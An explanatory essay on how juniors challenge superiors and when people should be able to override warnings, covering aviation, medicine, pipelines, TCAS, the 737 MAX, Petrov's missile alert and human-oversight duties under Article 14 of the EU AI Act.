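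A nurse mentor quoted in *Simulation-enhanced nurse mentoring to improve preeclampsia and eclampsia care* described how nurses in Bihar, India, used the rule with doctors. If a doctor ordered only a diuretic, a nurse would object that "we are not preventing the convulsions" and name the drug the patient needed for her blood pressure. This is much more than a hint because it tells the doctor what is wrong with the order and how to fix it.

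### Probe, alert, challenge, emergency

Besco argued in 1990 that when a captain's performance broke down, crews needed a rehearsed series of steps, each of which reduced the risk, rather than "creative ad-libbing". A post in *Graded Assertiveness Training Models*, a thread on a pilots' forum, credits him with the best-known series, PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency), and says that many airlines use some version of it.

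Pope's article includes a scenario that suits the four steps. A captain is flying an approach in low cloud. The instruments show the aircraft drifting to one side of the runway's centerline and below the glide slope (the correct descent path), with dots on the display marking how far off it is. The captain looks normal but makes no correction. The first officer's words below are invented.

| Step | What the first officer says | Purpose |
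|---|---|---|
| Probe | "We're one dot low and drifting left. Are you correcting?" | Finds out whether the captain has noticed, and lets him explain |
| Alert | "Two dots low now. If we stay down here, we could hit the ground short of the runway." | States the consequence |
| Challenge | "Captain, we need to go around now." | Names the remedy |
| Emergency | "I have control. Going around." | Replaces words with action |

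The first officer stops as soon as the captain corrects the approach or gives a reason that explains the readings. If the captain does neither, each step is more direct than the last. On Air Florida 90 the first officer became less direct. He proposed a check of the aircraft while it waited, then retreated to "maybe it is" during the takeoff roll. Rehearsing the sequence lets first officers decide to become more direct before they are under pressure.

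Challenging a captain in four steps also takes time. An airliner flying at 140 knots down a standard three-degree slope loses about 12 feet a second. If each line and the wait for an answer take five seconds, the four steps take 20 seconds and the aircraft descends about 250 feet. A first officer who starts at 250 feet would take control at about the moment of impact, so he has to skip the early steps. *My Aircraft!*, published by the aviation insurer Global Aerospace, advises an immediate change of control if the pilot flying does not correct a deviation that the other pilot has called out.

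At sea there is usually more time, and someone more senior to ask. The Nautical Institute's *The PACE model and assertiveness* calls the fourth step "escalate" and gives an example in which a chief officer orders a crewman to enter and clean an empty freshwater tank. The third officer asks why they have not tested the air, then warns that there may not be enough oxygen. He points out that the procedure requires a test, and finally says he will contact the ship's master.

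The chief officer replies that the tank held only fresh water, that its doors have been open for 12 hours, and that the ship leaves in two hours. The first two replies are evidence that the air is safe, although much weaker evidence than a test. The departure time is only a reason to hurry. By persisting, the third officer learns the real reason for the order. He only has to show that nobody has tested the air, not that the air is bad.

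### "I am concerned"

A shorter formula, common in health care, is CUS: "I am concerned, I am uncomfortable, this is a safety issue." TeamSTEPPS recommends it after two ordinary challenges have failed. *Twelve Tips for running in-situ simulation during a Coronavirus pandemic* gives a version that ends with "stop".

"I'm concerned" and "I'm uncomfortable" describe the speaker's feelings, so the speaker has to add the facts. At 18:02 on United 173, the flight engineer could have said, "I'm concerned about the fuel. I'm uncomfortable circling with 3,000 pounds, because that's less than 14 minutes. This is a safety issue, and we need to land now." The captain would have heard the remaining fuel in minutes, not just in pounds.

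Fixed wording can also work as a signal. Besco wanted airline pilots to have an equivalent of the fighter pilot's "Lead, break hard right", which a leader obeys at once. Such a phrase works only if leaders have learned it too and juniors save it for serious dangers. If staff say "this is a safety issue" about every late form, their colleagues will come to treat it like an alarm that is usually false.

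### Attitudes and behavior after training

In *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness*, Smith-Jentsch, Salas and Baker (1996) found that training improved people's attitudes toward speaking up even without practice, but that only practice with feedback made them behave more assertively in a later exercise. This makes sense if people already know they should speak up but find it hard to say the words to a superior.

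The evidence for CRM training as a whole is more favorable. O'Connor and colleagues (2008) pooled 16 evaluations in *Crew Resource Management Training Effectiveness* and found large effects on attitudes and behavior and a medium effect on knowledge. But CRM covers planning, workload and leadership as well as challenging the captain, so crews could improve overall even if first officers still only hinted at their concerns.

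Studies in health care have looked more directly at speaking up. *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) found only 14 relevant interventions among more than 3,000 records, with mixed results. Five of the interventions show how much the results varied.

| Training | Trainees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-challenge rule, with simulator practice | Anesthesia residents | Spoke up more in the simulator |
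| Workshop on speaking up | Practicing anesthesiologists | No significant change in the simulator |
| Teamwork training for newborn resuscitation | Resuscitation trainees | More questions and assertive remarks than a control group in a simulation |
| Videos of senior doctors recalling their own time as interns | Interns | Mixed results on attitudes; no significant change in behavior in role-play |
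| Videos of senior staff asking nurses to speak up, then action plans | Nurses | Higher scores on a speaking-up survey; no change in the control group |

The review's overall count is less reliable than these individual results. O'Donovan and McAuliffe list five interventions that improved questioning, challenging, reporting or speaking up, and three with mixed results. They include a course on reporting medical errors in both lists, but say elsewhere that it produced no significant change.

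The two anesthesia studies at the top of the table have conflicting results. Pian-Smith and colleagues (2009) trained residents, who then challenged others more often. The researchers had expected a higher rate still, because they had told the residents that they would have chances to practice speaking up. People who know what an exercise is about should do better in it than on an ordinary day.

*Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (Raemer, Kolbe and Minehart, 2016) reports a stricter test. During a compulsory course in Boston, 35 fully qualified anesthesiologists attended a 50-minute workshop before a simulated operation, and another 36 attended it afterward. During the operation, participants needed to speak up once each to a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anesthesiologist. The workshop made no significant difference in any of the three cases. According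 to O'Donovan and McAuliffe, only 25 percent of participants spoke up to the fellow anesthesiologist, so rank cannot account for all the silence.

The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. If 25 percent of people speak up without training, a trial of this size has about a four in five chance of detecting a rise to 57 percent, but would miss a rise to 40 percent about three times in four. The trial does show that a short workshop is unlikely to greatly change the behavior of experienced doctors.

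Afterward, the anesthesiologists said that uncertainty about the problem, respect for a colleague's experience and fear of repercussions had held them back. They said it helped to have set wording and a second opinion. They named familiarity with the other person as both a help and a hindrance, since a colleague one knows well is easier to approach but more awkward to offend.

The benefit of training may also depend on profession. *Speaking up for patient safety* (Weiss, 2014) tested a course that nurses and residents took together, and found that the nurses spoke up more afterward but the residents did not.

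Simulations can also teach juniors to expect, unrealistically, that persistence will work. In *Speaking Up Against Hierarchy*, 83 nursing students each had to correct a senior nurse who was giving wrong information about where to place an injection. The senior nurse took corrective action if the student challenged her twice. This is good practice in persisting, but it does not prepare students for a superior who still refuses after two clear challenges.

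### Why the effect on accidents is unknown

O'Connor and colleagues had too little data to estimate whether CRM prevents accidents. Airline accidents are so rare that a trial could hardly settle the question. Suppose training prevented 20 percent of all accidents, Tarnow's upper estimate. To have a four in five chance of detecting that effect, researchers would need to follow trained and untrained crews through equal numbers of flights until the untrained crews had about 350 accidents. If untrained crews had, say, one accident per million flights, each group would need 350 million flights. No airline would leave crews untrained for that long, and regulators would not allow it.

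Comparisons over time do little to show whether CRM works, because airlines introduced better aircraft and terrain warnings in the same decades. Pandolfo and colleagues write that CRM improved listening, but they rely on the before-and-after comparison whose published statistics contradict each other.

Hospitals have more incidents to count, but the counts are hard to interpret. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe one program after which the number of serious events and near misses that required an investigation fell markedly. After another, the number of concerns that staff reported about colleagues' behavior rose over three years. Either change could mean that the program worked, but recorded near misses can also fall because people have stopped reporting them, and complaints can rise because behavior has got worse.

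### What leaders can do

The clearest evidence about leaders comes from a simulated operation to remove a fallopian tube. In *Influence of surgeon behavior on trainee willingness to speak up* (2014), by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues, 55 medical students learned to burn tissue before cutting it. Each then assisted a senior surgeon who followed a randomly assigned script, either encouraging ("Your opinion is important") or discouraging ("Do what I say. Save questions for next time"). Later the surgeon told the student to cut without burning.

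The researchers counted students as speaking up if they questioned the order and did not cut. In the encouraged group, 23 of 28 (82 percent) spoke up, compared with 8 of 27 (30 percent) in the discouraged group. With so few students, the true difference could be from about 30 to 75 percentage points, but even 30 points would be a large effect for a few sentences.

The experiment had no group with a neutral surgeon, so it cannot show how much encouragement helped and how much discouragement hurt. The discouraging surgeon had also told students not to ask questions, which goes beyond being brusque. The mistake contradicted something the students had just learned, so they had little reason to doubt themselves. A friendly captain may not be enough to get a first officer to speak up when the officer is unsure what a gauge means.

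Avoiding rudeness may not be enough either. In *Maybe I'm not that approachable* (Pack, Columbus and colleagues, 2022), 13 obstetricians made deliberate errors during a simulated birth at a Canadian hospital, in front of 26 nurses, midwives, residents and family doctors who did not know the errors were scripted. For example, the obstetricians skipped safety steps before a forceps delivery and asked for a drug that was unsafe for the patient because she had asthma. They behaved as they might on a bad night, but did not bully anyone.

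The obstetricians expected their colleagues to stop them, but the teams often went along. "Nobody from the team questioned the ridiculousness that I was doing," one said. Pack and colleagues did not count the challenges, so there is no rate to compare with other experiments. But the obstetricians learned that they had overestimated how safe others felt correcting them, which is hard for leaders to discover when their team stays quiet.

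Pack's interviewees described three habits that make a leader approachable. One is to be around and willing to talk. A resident recalled seeing an on-call obstetrician drive back into the hospital garage, and described him as someone they would not feel comfortable contacting. Another is to think aloud, so that others can hear that the leader is unsure. A captain might say, "I think we have 40 minutes of fuel, but check me," which makes challenging him a task he has assigned. The third is to discuss afterward what went wrong, including the leader's own mistakes.

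A leader's choice of words may matter too. *We can do it! Inclusive leader language promotes voice behavior* (Weiss, Kolbe and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes implicit inclusion, such as saying "we", from explicit invitations and thanks. In her earlier thesis, Weiss found that a leading physician's use of "we" made residents more willing to speak up. It had the same effect on nurses only if they felt that nurses and physicians had close relations. Otherwise, nurses may reasonably wonder whether a physician's "we" includes them. *I like what you are saying, but only if i feel safe* summarizes the later research as showing that nurses needed more affirmation than physicians did.

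These habits encourage people to speak, but a leader also has to listen well. Pandolfo and colleagues point out that existing training for listeners mostly tries to improve their attitudes, for example by teaching them to suspend judgment. It may not teach the skills a captain needs, such as deciding between two conflicting warnings or rejecting a mistaken one without silencing the speaker. They propose teaching with transcripts of real conversations and giving leaders feedback on how they respond. They also intend their coding scheme, EARS, to be used to measure listening before and after training, although coders would first have to agree better on what counts as a dismissal.

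New courses still mainly train the person who gives the warning. *Effectiveness of an Immersive Virtual Reality Simulation Speak-Up Training Program* (2025) describes 200 minutes of training in which new nurses learn the two-challenge rule and CUS. No comparable study seems to have tested whether training makes captains or surgeons respond better to a warning.

### Where to spend the effort

One good argument for training juniors is that practice changed behavior in some studies. Another is that a junior may someday face a leader who has not learned to listen, or who is unconscious. Simulator practice in taking over from an incapacitated captain has worked well, and it depends only on the first officer.

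Pack and colleagues object that training juniors to challenge makes the least powerful people responsible for the problem and expects them to take the risk of speaking up. More speaking up also means more false warnings. Noort, Reader and Gillespie (2019), in *Speaking Up to Prevent Harm*, reason that when a false alarm does little harm and an accident does a great deal, a rational speaker will raise many false alarms for each true one. Successful training for juniors would therefore give leaders more warnings to sort through, and leaders who have not learned to do this may start dismissing them all.

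The main reason to start with leaders is how much the surgeon affects whether juniors speak up. A danger noticed by a junior leads to action only if the junior speaks up and the leader responds, so the two probabilities multiply. Suppose that 30 percent of juniors speak up, as in the discouraged group, and that the leader acts on half of what he hears (an invented figure). Then roughly 15 percent of the dangers that juniors notice lead to action.

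| Change | Juniors who speak up | Warnings acted on | Dangers acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 15% |
| An assertiveness course (invented effect) | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| The leader acts on every true warning | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| The leader's manner becomes encouraging | 82% | 50% | 41% |

A leader cannot act on a warning that nobody gives him, so his manner beforehand can matter more than his response. The surgeon in the experiment was following a script, so although the result shows how an encouraging manner affects students, it does not show that a course can teach a domineering surgeon to adopt that manner and keep it.

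Skeptics doubt that training of either kind can outlast the effects of status. Their best evidence is the failure of the Boston workshop among experiments and, among studies of working crews, the survey by Perkins and colleagues. Two-thirds of the pilots surveyed recalled hesitating to speak up, despite decades of CRM, and some described captains who micromanaged or demeaned them. The survey shows that training has not removed the problem, but without untrained pilots for comparison, it can't show whether training has reduced it. Hesitation may have been much more common before CRM.

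Hierarchy does not seem to make silence permanent. *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026), a statement from AACN, the American critical-care nurses' association, reports a survey of more than 3,500 clinicians and administrators. About 32 percent said they speak up when they see colleagues doing something potentially harmful, compared with 10 percent in 2005. Respondents were describing their own behavior, and a company that sells communication training co-sponsored both surveys. The figures also don't show whether training caused the change.

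The skeptics have a stronger case when they say that a course cannot succeed without support from the organization around it. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe how D. F. O'Leary led two new healthcare project teams in the same supportive style. People came to feel fully safe to speak in only one of them, which had stable members and a tradition of shared decisions. *Courageous leadership and nurses’ speaking-up' behavior*, a 2026 survey of nurses, likewise concludes that making people feel safe may not be enough without clear ways to report concerns, protection from retaliation and timely answers.

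On present evidence, a hospital or airline with a limited budget should probably start with how its leaders behave, because that has the largest measured effect and each captain flies with many first officers. It should also have juniors rehearse the last steps of a challenge, including taking over, in case the captain does not respond.

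## Rules and designs that limit the power to override

Training may change how captains use their power to override warnings, but neither training nor clearer alerts take that power away. Engineers, regulators and employers can limit it with binding rules that set the response in advance, independent reviewers who can question or block a decision to dismiss a warning, and automatic systems that act without waiting for anyone to agree.

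### Alerts that carry more information

Many alarms are either on or off, although their sensors measure a quantity. A graded alert keeps more of that information by showing how strong the evidence is. Suppose the alarm from Manzey's experiments had two levels, a caution at the lower of the thresholds worked out earlier and a warning at the higher. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 moments, 100 of them dangerous.

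| Signal | Real dangers | False alarms | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single alarm at the lower threshold | 95 | 630 | 13% |
| Graded alert: caution only | 52 | 540 | 9% |
| Graded alert: warning | 43 | 90 | 32% |

An operator with time to check 133 signals would find about 17 dangers by checking single alarms at random, but 43 by checking warnings from the same sensor. However, a caution is less likely to be true than the single alarm was, so operators may learn to ignore cautions, and more than half of the detected dangers trigger only a caution.

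Designers can also prevent needless alerts. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system, TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft and tells pilots to climb, descend or level off if one comes too close. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a study for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol, found that 65 percent of the instructions it examined were orders to level off. These orders typically occur when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly toward its assigned altitude while another is flying at the next level. Often the first aircraft would have leveled off anyway, but TCAS has no information about its assigned altitude. Airbus offers a function that reduces these alerts in congested airspace by having the autopilot approach the assigned altitude more gently.

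Suppressing alerts after they arise is riskier. Doctors overrode most of the genetic painkiller alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before, but a hospital that stopped showing these alerts would also lose the 40 percent that doctors heeded.

Showing the reason for an alert can help people who have time to read it. On the Korean Air freighter, a display with all three bank readings side by side would have shown the captain which instrument disagreed with the other two. Near the ground, a pilot can probably use no more explanation than a spoken phrase. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, say that automatic alerts for unstable approaches might improve decisions to go around more than any other measure. They argue that such alerts leave less room for a pilot's subjective judgment, but they did not test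 this.

### A go-around that any pilot can call

If the crew must go around whenever any member calls for it, a first officer can end a dangerous approach without persuading the captain. But crews still land from about 95 percent of unstable approaches. The UK Civil Aviation Authority warned in *Unstable Approaches Continued to Landing* (August 2026) that such landings were increasing.

The rule depends on someone calling for a go-around, and Fabre reports in The Conversation that first officers do so less often than captains. Blajev and Curtis's report includes a survey in which 2,340 pilots described a recent unstable approach that had ended in a landing or a go-around. Those who described a go-around were four times as likely to say that another crew member had prompted it. Those who had landed were less comfortable challenging others or being challenged, and were likely to feel inhibited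 when the authority gradient was steep.

If a pilot had experienced both kinds of approach, the researchers randomly chose which one to ask about. This helps rule out differences between the pilots as an explanation, but differences between the approaches could still explain the result. When an approach is obviously bad, a colleague is more likely to prompt a go-around, and the pilot flying is more likely to go around even without a prompt.

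Blajev and Curtis propose making the warning a routine call. On every approach, the pilot who does not make the go-around decision would announce at a set height whether the aircraft is stable, and the other pilot would have to answer. If it is unstable at 500 feet, the calls would continue every 100 feet until the problem is fixed or the aircraft reaches a point where the call becomes "go around". AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) gives a stricter version, in which the reply to "500 feet, unstable" is an immediate "go-around".

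When a call is required, a first officer has to justify staying silent rather than speaking up. The calls should also continue until touchdown, because in a 16-year study, just over half of the aircraft that ran off the runway on landing had made a stable approach. Blajev and Curtis proposed trials of these procedures, so the effect on compliance is unknown.

Pilots also ignore the rule because they think it is too strict. Those who had landed from unstable approaches tended to see their company's limits as unrealistic. Some companies seem to agree, since many airlines' manuals tell crews to go around after breaking one limit, but their flight-data programs report an approach only if it broke more than one.

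If crews went around from every unstable approach, the number of go-arounds would rise more than tenfold. In data from almost 500,000 flights, 0.29 percent of approaches ended in a go-around, while 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches are unstable. If one in ten go-arounds still had a potentially hazardous outcome, there would be three or four such outcomes per 1,000 approaches.

The Civil Aviation Authority says that continuing an unstable approach makes an adverse event, such as a hard landing or tail strike, 80 to 100 times as likely. It does not give the underlying rate, and a tail strike is worse than many go-around problems, such as briefly exceeding a speed limit. These figures therefore cannot show whether every mildly unstable approach should end in a go-around.

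Blajev and Curtis would loosen the limits so that very low-risk approaches no longer break them, in the hope that crews would respect the limits that remain. The Civil Aviation Authority leaves final authority with the captain, but says he should continue only if he can name a specific hazard that makes going around more dangerous, such as a fault in the aircraft. A tight schedule or lack of confidence in flying the maneuver does not count. This reserves the override for real exceptions, though a captain can still invent a reason afterward unless someone checks it against the flight data.

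### Time limits on a pipeline

A fixed time limit ends a debate even if people still disagree. Enbridge had a ten-minute rule for this purpose, but its staff found a way around it at Marshall. A US rule adopted in 2022 requires operators of many new and replaced pipelines to close their valves within 30 minutes of identifying a rupture. This doesn't limit the delay before the operator accepts that the pipe has broken, which was the problem at Marshall.

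A stricter limit could have the control system stop the pumps ten minutes after the first alarm unless someone outside the control room approved more time. That person could insist on a field inspection first. This would cause many needless shutdowns, since most leak alarms at Edmonton were harmless. It would also give the company an incentive to make the alarms more accurate or, less helpfully, to raise their thresholds.

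### The duty to follow a collision warning

When two aircraft with TCAS are on a collision course, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. If one pilot does the opposite while the other crew complies, both aircraft climb or both descend, and they can collide.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. A Swiss controller who was working alone noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued a command to climb, and the freighter's issued a command to descend. One of the Russian pilots pointed out the command to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The freighter's crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.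 They collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

The instructor overrode an automated warning and a colleague's reminder of it to obey the air traffic controller. International guidance at the time did not make clear enough which instruction took priority, and the same conflict had nearly caused a collision over Japan the year before. International rules now give priority to the automated warning system, TCAS. Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, states that pilots "shall follow" the TCAS instruction even if it conflicts with the controller's.

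Michalski and Drozdowski used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace to see how pilots respond to instructions. They could assess the response to 1,032 of the 1,176 initial instructions that lasted at least eight seconds. Each column below covers only the instructions that lasted at least that long.

| Aircraft's movement | After 8 seconds | After 12 seconds | After 16 seconds |
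|---|---|---|---|
| As instructed | 38% | 55% | 58% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 11% |
| Opposite | 34% | 17% | 11% |
| Excessive | 5% | 11% | 20% |

The eight-second figures overstate how often pilots disobey. International standards allow pilots five seconds to react, so a crew whose aircraft is descending when TCAS orders a climb can respond as expected and still be short of the required rate three seconds later. The share of aircraft moving the wrong way had halved by 12 seconds, which suggests that many pilots were responding slowly rather than refusing to comply.

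Delay explains only part of the noncompliance. For orders to climb or descend, compliance never exceeded 33 percent, even at 16 seconds or under another method that allowed for reaction time. Under that method, about 40 percent of responses were too weak and only about 5 percent went the wrong way. Most of these pilots apparently tried to comply but did so poorly, which a rule cannot fix unless pilots also practice. According to *TCAS RA Survey*, crews train for some of the rarer and more demanding instructions only about 30 percent of the time.

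Some pilots disregard an instruction because they can see the other aircraft and think it will miss them. The pilots' association IFALPA warns that the aircraft they see may not be the one on the display, FlightGlobal reports. Seeing the other aircraft is unlikely to be the main reason pilots disregard instructions, because Michalski and Drozdowski also found poor compliance at high altitudes, where pilots are less likely to see each other in time.

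American rules allow pilots to disregard TCAS if they have definitely seen the other aircraft. The US business aviation association (NBAA, 2012) reported that American pilots complied with about 65 to 70 percent of instructions that required a maneuver. That is higher than the European figures despite the looser American rule, but the two datasets probably define compliance differently.

Michalski and Drozdowski found that aircraft passed each other with more vertical space when crews followed TCAS instructions correctly. But a duty to obey can't help when TCAS is set to show nearby traffic without giving instructions. It was set this way for at least five minutes on 696 of 122,068 airline flights, and the researchers think most of these crews had selected the setting by mistake.

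### Someone else to review the dismissal

The person who receives a warning often has a reason to want it to be false, because acting on it means delay or embarrassment. An organization can therefore have someone else set the alert thresholds and review decisions to dismiss warnings. OceanGate interpreted the readings from its own submersible, so it had no such separation.

If there is time, a rule can require a second person to agree before a dismissal takes effect. Suppose a shift lead dismisses 30 percent of true alarms. If the reviewer goes along with half of these mistakes, the control room misses 15 percent of true alarms. If the reviewer usually defers and goes along with nine in ten, it misses 27 percent. The reviewer should therefore have separate information and no reason to please the shift lead.

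Airlines can review cockpit overrides only after the flight. They already have flight data that reveal most unstable landings. Blajev and Curtis recommend that managers follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew, and Michalski and Drozdowski want airlines to give pilots feedback on how they responded to TCAS. After an unstable approach at Darwin, Australia, in 2025, the airline reminded its crews that they must report all such approaches and that it does not punish go-arounds, according to ATSB's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin*.

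Reviewers can be as complacent as the people they review. Only 14 of the 128 airline managers in Blajev and Curtis's report gave a realistic figure for how often their crews went around when they should have. The managers who saw the most risk more often held jobs in which they could only make recommendations. Few of the managers who opened the survey completed it, so these results may not be typical, but those who did not respond were probably no more concerned.

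Independent reviewers can also decide wrongly, as the specialists' arbitration in the London mammogram study showed. The organization also has to find out later which dismissals were wrong.

### Machines that act by themselves

An automatic system can save a pilot who cannot respond to warnings. Since late 2014, many US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, it predicts a crash by combining the aircraft's position and performance with a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. In one case, a student pilot passed out during a hard maneuver and regained consciousness as the aircraft was recovering from its dive.

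Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft saved by July 2020. Before the system, flying into the ground caused about 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Both counts come from the system's developers, and neither includes the times it pulled up needlessly. But it is fairly clear that a fighter diving toward the ground with an unconscious pilot would have crashed without the system.

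Auto GCAS also avoids much of the usual trade-off between early warnings and false alarms. Suppose a fighter is losing 500 feet a second. A warning that gives the pilot five seconds to react has to sound 2,500 feet above the height where an automatic pull-up has to begin. Many pilots flying low on purpose would turn away within those 2,500 feet, so a system that waits can activate only for those who don't.

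Waiting also keeps the system from interfering with the pilot. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, says the system must activate only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. The pilot can override it. Pilots initially resisted the idea, but an engineer quoted in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot* said their opinion reversed completely within weeks of the system's introduction.

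The system depends on accurate position data and an accurate map, and protects only against hitting the ground. The laboratory has developed a version that also avoids other aircraft, but reported that it could not put this into service without a suitable data link between the fighters. An airliner cannot pull up as sharply as a fighter, so a similar system would have to act earlier, when the danger is less certain.

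Some airliners use a milder form of automation. According to 50 Sky Shades, an aviation news site, Airbus equipped its A380 and A350 to fly TCAS instructions automatically, partly because it feared pilots would respond too slowly or incorrectly. The European radar data suggest that this fear was justified.

### Petrov and the missile alert

In some cases, removing the power to override a warning could be disastrous. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet bunker that monitored early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He was right, and the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

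Petrov reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Some invented numbers show how strong the first argument was. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a given night was 1 in 100,000, the chance that an attack would appear as only five missiles was 1 in 50, and the chance of a false alert like this one was 1 in 1,000. The odds that the alert was real were then

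(1/100,000 × 1/50) ÷ (1/1,000) = 1/5,000

Petrov had no power to launch missiles, and his superiors might have rejected the alert. But they would have had only minutes to decide, and nobody could have reversed a nuclear launch. Petrov later said he had not been certain the alert was false. The case shows why a person should be able to reject such an alert, although it can't show how often people in his position would judge correctly.

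### The Boeing 737 MAX

Petrov had time to doubt the alert because the satellite system left the response to people. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS acted automatically. It was meant to push the nose down if the wing met the air at too steep an angle, but it relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors for that angle.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose of Lion Air Flight 610 down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times with the switches on his control wheel. Soon after he handed control to the first officer, the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manual. The day before, another crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft with an extra pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the motor that MCAS used and landed safely.

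By the time Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, pilots had been told that they could stop MCAS from pushing the nose down by switching off the motor it used. The crew did so, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They apparently switched the motor on again, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

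Both crews could override the software, but to do so they had to diagnose the fault and carry out the right steps while several other alarms were sounding. Boeing had assumed that pilots would do this within seconds. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and never pushes harder than the pilots can counter by pulling back on the controls.

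### When a rule should bind

Whether to allow an override depends on how well the person in charge can tell true alerts from false ones. Using the symbols from the rule for acting, let *q* be the chance that an alert is true, *C* the cost of acting needlessly and *M* the cost of ignoring a true alert. If the person dismisses a share *g* of false alerts and a share *b* of true ones, the power to override does more good than harm when

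(1 − *q*) × *g* × *C* > *q* × *b* × *M*

The left side is what the person saves by dismissing false alerts, and the right side is the harm from dismissing true ones. Suppose that 1 percent of alerts are true, that dismissing a true alert is 1,000 times as bad as a needless response, and that the person dismisses 90 percent of false alerts. The override is then worth keeping only if the person dismisses fewer than about 9 percent of true alerts. If half of the alerts are true, the limit falls to about 0.09 percent, which hardly anyone could meet.

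A binding rule makes most sense when the alert is reliable and the response does little harm and can be reversed. A rule also makes more sense when time is short, because people who cannot check an alert are worse at telling true alerts from false ones. Collision avoidance fits these conditions well, and each crew has another reason to obey the alert, because the other crew is relying on it to do so. Stopping a pipeline costs little compared with a large spill, but operators usually have time to check an alarm, so a short deadline for that check suits them better than an immediate shutdown after every alarm.

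Judgment is better when a needless response could be catastrophic, as in Petrov's case, or when the person has good evidence that the machine lacks. For example, a captain might know that another aircraft is in the path of the go-around. The person also needs time to use that evidence, and the 737 MAX crews did not have enough.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law generally protects the power to override AI systems. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and guard against automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. These abilities must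 be appropriate and proportionate to the circumstances.

The requirement does not apply yet. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure, recruitment and law enforcement. For AI in regulized products such as medical devices, which would include software that reads mammograms, the requirement starts on 2 August 2028. These dates are fixed. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly. Aircraft come under separate aviation law.

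The 737 MAX crews had cutoff switches but too little time and information, so a stop button alone would not have been enough. Article 14 of the AI Act also requires that people be able to understand the system and detect its faults. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that organizations that use high-risk systems must choose competent overseers, and under the act these people need training, authority and support.

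The article does not seem to prevent an employer from telling staff when to use their power to disregard an output. A gas company could buy a leak detector that operators can overrule, and still require them to shut down the line if they cannot explain an alarm within ten minutes.

Article 14 mainly addresses the risk of people trusting a machine too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, it generally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require a second person to confirm that an alert is false before an operator dismisses it.
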